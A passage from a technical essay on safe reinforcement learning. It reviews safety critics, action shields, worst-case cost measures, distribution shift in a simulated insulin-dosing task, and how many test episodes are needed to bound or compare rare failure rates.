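where p is how often the task policy proposes a risky action, δ is how much better safe actions are than risky ones, and e is how often the recovery policy fails to choose a safe action. With p = 0.2, δ = 1 and e = 0.05, the first term is 0.19. With p = 0.0001, it is about 0.0001, far below a second term of the order of 0.05, so the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement. It concerns performance and not the number of failures, but their experiments also relied on frequent danger. Their method reduced failures in real-robot training by 73%, on tasks they chose because failures were likely. *Arrive and Survive* (2026), which introduces a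 method that learns from a one-bit failure signal, likewise tests it on failure-prone tasks.

A critic can learn from near misses, which are much more common than accidents, but this helps it predict accidents only if both have the same causes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* gives its critic a label at every step, and argues that labels tied to a single final event poorly represent a sequence such as stumble, recovery and fall. Even with a label at every step, a critic trained on a robot that often trips on carpets won't learn to predict a fall caused by a broken knee joint.

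Recorded failures, as in Recovery RL, can also fill the gap if designers can think of the failure and staging it is practical. Experience from other tasks can help too. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) finds that safety information transfers well between tasks, but warns that agents can learn to overestimate risk and then stop exploring.

Weaker agents provide the best evidence for learning about rare failures. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained simulated humanoids to stand. After about 300,000 episodes of training, the finished agent fell once in 110,000 episodes in the median case, so it provided almost no examples of falls. They therefore trained a network on records of earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often, to predict falls from the starting posture. The network is essentially a safety critic for the start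 of an episode. By testing the postures with the highest predicted risk, they found a fall after 33 episodes on average instead of 110,000.

A learned danger estimate can be useful even when failures are very rare, as long as the weak agents and the finished agent fail in related ways. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient if the finished agent fails in entirely new ways. They also tried repeating the starting postures that had led to falls in training. One of five humanoid agents did not fall from any of these postures, although it could still fall from others. Their network chose test cases and did not control the robot, so the experiment does not show that a critic trained this way could prevent the falls.

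### Danger unlike past danger

Safety Gym's random layouts all come from one distribution, so a robot meets the same kinds of hazard in training and testing. Ray and colleagues did not split the layouts into training and test sets, although their software allows it. For future work, they proposed two transfer tests that change either the safety requirements or the task while keeping the other fixed.

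*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) reports a more demanding test in a medical simulator. Kwon, Lamp and Feng used eight methods, including PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, to train policies that recommend insulin doses and meals for people with diabetes. Each policy was trained on one simulated patient and then tested on others whose bodies reacted differently. They measured the share of time that patients' blood glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

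For seven of the eight methods, the share of time patients spent in the safe range was 8 to 13 percentage points lower for unseen patients. The eighth, PCPO, did badly on both groups. With PPO-Lagrangian the share fell from 85% to 75%, so unseen patients spent about two thirds more time outside the safe range. A more varied training group would probably have narrowed the gap. None of the eight methods checks individual actions with a safety critic, so the results don't show whether CSC or Recovery RL would have done better. But a critic trained on one patient would have had the same problem, since its training data would not have included how the others react.

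Kwon and colleagues then added a shield that forecasts each patient's glucose, adapting to the patient's recent history. It discourages doses for which the forecast falls below 80 mg/dL, which is 10 mg/dL above the clinical limit. For patients with type 2 diabetes and an insulin pump, the shield raised time in range under PPO-Lagrangian by 14 percentage points, to 93%. For those without a pump, it raised time in range by 4.5 points.

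The shield answers the objection about unfamiliar danger well, because it adapts to a new patient without retraining the policy. It works if recent readings show how the patient differs from the training patient. But those readings cannot show that the patient is about to eat an unannounced meal, and Kwon and colleagues warn that such events, or acute stress, may invalidate the forecasts. Their proof that the shield keeps glucose above the limit assumes that the forecast is rarely too high by more than the margin, which is most doubtful in the unusual situations that could lead to a catastrophe.

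### A shield that never repeats a mistake

A more modest aim is to make each catastrophic mistake only once. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, give the agent a list of catastrophic mistakes, stored as state-action pairs. The list starts empty, and the agent adds an entry after each catastrophic mistake. The shield then blocks that action in that state. Several agents can share the list, and it remains valid when the task changes.

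The guarantee requires three strong assumptions. The states must be discrete, because a robot with continuous positions almost never returns to exactly the same state. The list must fit in memory. The agent must also learn which action caused the catastrophe, and that may not be the last one. If a car enters an icy bend too fast, the driver may be unable to prevent the crash once in the bend, so blocking the final turn of the wheel would be useless. Shperberg and colleagues suggest finding the responsible action by running a simulator backwards or asking accident investigators.

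ShieldPPO, which combines the list with PPO, was tested in LavaGrid, a small grid world where stepping into lava ends the episode. About 94% of episodes contain no lava, and the rest have one of 2 × 10²⁵ possible lava arrangements. The agent cannot see the lava and receives only a code for the current arrangement, so it cannot apply what it learns about one arrangement to another. The arrangements are deliberately unrelated because each stands for a different kind of event, such as a dog running in front of a car or a patch of ice.

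Over five runs, only ShieldPPO converged to an optimal policy, and it never repeated a mistake, while every other method repeated at least one within the first 200 episodes. Two versions of WCSAC, the worst-case method from the Recovery RL reruns, made fewer mistakes than ShieldPPO, but only because they learned to hardly move. Ten agents sharing one list reached the optimal policy about ten times faster than with separate lists. In a version with three possible goals, ShieldPPO solved the task after about 30,000 steps on average, and every other method learned to stay in place.

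Blocking repeated mistakes prevents few catastrophes if most of them are new. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of fatal mistake, and in each episode an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of making each kind. Over 100,000 episodes, an agent makes about 100 fatal mistakes, or about 95 if it keeps a list of past mistakes and never repeats them. If a fleet shares the list over 10 million episodes, it makes about 1,000 fatal mistakes instead of 10,000. The list is therefore nearly useless for a single robot but valuable for a large fleet, though each kind of mistake still has to happen once before the list can block it.

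Unlike a list, a safety critic can identify danger in a state the agent has never visited, but the next update to its network can make it stop flagging a danger it previously identified. Shperberg and colleagues suggest combining a list with a learned shield, which would prevent repeated mistakes and might prevent some first ones, but they leave this combination to future work.

### Average cost and the worst episodes

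A policy with a low average cost can still have very bad episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, ran each trained policy for 100 episodes on Safety-Gymnasium tasks and averaged the cost of the ten worst. The cost limit was 25, and each row of the table averages three training runs. Their own method, OQ-SAC, uses a cost critic that predicts a range of possible costs instead of one average.

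| Task | Method | Return | Average cost | Average cost of the worst tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | −0.2 | 55 | 475 |
| PointGoal2 | PPO-Lagrangian | 5.5 | 90 | 297 |
| PointPush1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 8 | 76 |
| Ant with a speed limit | SAC-Lagrangian | 2,909 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
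| HalfCheetah with a speed limit | OQ-SAC | 2,868 | 0 | 0 |

On PointPush1, SAC-Lagrangian's average cost of 8 is far below the limit. But the worst tenth of episodes accounts for 7.6 of that 8, and the other episodes average about 0.4. On both Goal tasks, the method with the lower average cost had the higher cost in its worst episodes. The reversal on PointGoal1 could be due to chance, since it is based on three runs per method and ten bad episodes per run. The gap on PointGoal2 is larger.

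Setting a stricter limit, so that even the worst episodes stay within the original one, worked on the speed-limit tasks but failed on PointGoal1. On the speed-limit tasks, Lagrangian methods with a stricter limit also produced safe policies, though Tetteh and Fleming tested this with only one seed. On PointGoal1, they tried four families of stricter constraints, and in all of them the return collapsed before the worst tenth of episodes came close to the original limit.

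One of the four families used a critic with essentially the same recursion as SQRL's, in 13 configurations. These configurations used the critic to steer training, not to check each action, so they do not test CSC or Recovery RL. The recursion does not suit episodes that continue after a violation, but it is probably not the main problem, because a critic that estimated the distribution of total cost also failed. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the worst episodes can be controlled only where a policy can reliably be both safe and successful, which may be impossible if hazards lie on most routes to the goal.

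A catastrophe may occur only once in thousands of episodes, which makes it much rarer than even the worst tenth of outcomes, and it may be far more serious than anything else in the test. Costs of 0 or 1, as in Safety Gym, cannot represent that difference in severity. *OopsieVerse* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation with damage-aware simulation, is an attempt to account for it.

Giving severe events a higher cost does not solve the problem. Suppose a catastrophe has a cost of 10,000 and the policy causes one per 1,000 episodes. This adds 10 to the average cost, so a policy with no other costs still satisfies a limit of 25. *SteinGate* (2026) makes the same objection to limits on expected cost. A stricter limit of 5 would forbid this policy, but with 30 episodes per update, 97% of batches would contain no catastrophe and so would not raise the multiplier.

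*BCPPO* (2026) also notes that some cost estimates are based on little data because the events are rare. Its method penalises actions on which several cost critics disagree, but it does not treat this disagreement as the probability of a rare outcome. This is sensible, because critics that have all missed the same danger can give similar estimates that are wrong.

A better reply is to estimate the worst outcomes from moderately bad ones. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a result from statistics about how the highest values of many distributions tail off. They collect the episodes with above-average cost and fit a curve to the excess x:

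probability that the excess is at most x = 1 − (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ determines how slowly the probability of very high costs declines. The method then constrains a high percentile of the cost instead of the average, and replays the most extreme records more often. Gao and colleagues report significantly fewer violations during training than with earlier methods.

It is unclear how far such a curve can be trusted beyond the data. With σ = 20, the worst tenth of the above-average episodes have an excess of at least 58 if ξ is 0.2 and 76 if ξ is 0.4. A few hundred episodes might not be enough to distinguish these two curves, but for the worst thousandth, the excess is at least 298 with the first curve and 742 with the second. The method also needs costs that vary in size, so it cannot extrapolate if the only cost is a failure that ends the episode.

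### How many episodes a test needs

If a policy fails in an episode with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so n episodes without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3/n. Tomilin and colleagues evaluated each CRAX policy on 128 episodes. A policy that completes all 128 without a failure could still fail in about 2.3% of episodes.

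Comparing two methods takes many more episodes. To distinguish failure rates p₁ and p₂ with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference) at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

n = 7.85 · (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

episodes when both rates are small. For rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, this gives about 470,000 episodes per method, in which the methods would have about 47 and 24 failures.

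| Failure rate | Clean episodes needed to rule it out | Episodes per method to distinguish it from half that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 470,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 47 million |

A fast simulator can easily run the 470,000 episodes in the third row. At 1,000 steps per episode, they total 470 million steps, which would take about eight minutes at the top speed reported for CRAX. A real robot that needs one minute per episode would take almost eleven months of continuous running. The lack of large tests in simulation is therefore mostly due to habit, while on real hardware the time required is a real obstacle. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car for which one accident outweighs 100 million miles of accident-free driving. By the 3/n rule, its manufacturer would need 300 million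 accident-free miles to show that the car is worth deploying.

They also demonstrate the problem with 50 versions of their humanoid agent. Under random testing, 36 of the 50 had not fallen by the end of the evaluation, so the test could not rank those 36. They addressed this by testing dangerous starting postures more often and correcting for the extra tests afterwards. Suppose dangerous postures make up 1% of normal episodes but half of a 1,000-episode test. Each fall from a dangerous starting posture then counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 falls. If 10 of the 500 dangerous episodes end in a fall and none of the others do, the estimated rate of falls is 10 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 1 in 5,000 episodes.

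With this method, Uesato and colleagues needed about 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, compared with 510,000 under random testing. This reduction depends on the network that picks the postures. If it rates a dangerous posture as safe, the test will seldom include that posture and will probably underestimate the risk. Training the network on weaker agents makes this less likely, because the network then tends to overestimate the risk.

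### Why training episodes cannot replace a test

The 3/n rule assumes independent episodes from a single policy, so it can mislead when applied to training runs, which have far more episodes than evaluations but change the policy along the way. Suppose the last 3,000 episodes of a run contain no failures. The rule would give an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate. But if the program updates the policy after every 30 episodes, those 3,000 episodes come from 100 different policies. Only 30 come from the last policy that acted, and 30 episodes without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of almost 10%.

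The episodes also influence each other. In CSC, a failure makes the filter stricter for the whole next batch, and the critic learns from it too. But one bad update can cause a cluster of failures, which are counted separately even though they share a cause. During training, the policy usually acts with some deliberate randomness that is removed when it is put to use, so even an exact failure rate for training may not apply afterwards.

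A large test of frozen policies avoids these problems. But with only one policy per method, 470,000 episodes can show which policy is safer, not which method tends to produce safer policies. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), a previously trained safety policy guards the agent while it explores. The agent made no mistakes in three runs with one such policy, but more than 25 with the worst one. Comparing methods therefore requires repeating everything, including pre-training, with many seeds.

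### An experiment that would be informative

Recent tests partly address these gaps by measuring the worst tenth of episodes, trying policies on unseen patients, or collecting failures that need human help. A more informative experiment would include both rare and unfamiliar failures and count every failure.

An experiment could start with a navigation task in which a failure ends the episode, and add several dangerous situations, such as a slippery patch, a falling object and a person stepping out from behind a pillar. Researchers would train CSC, Recovery RL, SAC-Lagrangian and plain SAC on the same learning algorithm. They would repeat the training with each situation occurring in 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 episodes, and keep everything else the same. With 20 seeds per combination and 10 million steps per run, the experiment would take 320 runs and 3.2 billion steps,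 less than 1% of the steps in the main CRAX comparison.

Some situations would appear only in the final test, and they should differ in kind from the training situations. For example, a critic that has learned about slippery patches should be tested with a falling object, because a slippery patch in a new place would be a much weaker test.

The count would include every failure in the pre-training recordings, in the runs used to choose hyperparameters, and in training itself. All methods should have access to the same recordings, and each should also run without them. The researchers would report the failures at each stage separately, because some do less damage than others, and then give the total.

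The final test could be much smaller than the table suggests, because the researchers know how often each situation occurs. Suppose a falling object appears in 1 in 2,000 episodes. One policy fails in 20% of these cases and another in 10%, so their overall failure rates are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000. Random testing would need about 470,000 episodes per policy to detect this difference. If the researchers make the object fall in every test episode, about 200 per policy are enough. They would still need many ordinary episodes to find failures that nobody had anticipated.

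If the critics' lead over SAC-Lagrangian shrinks as situations become rarer, the existing benchmarks overstate how much critics help against rare failures. If the lead persists in familiar situations but disappears in new ones, the critics have learned only particular dangers, and more recordings of the same kind will not help. If Recovery RL leads only when the count excludes failures in its recordings, it has moved failures to an earlier stage without reducing their number.
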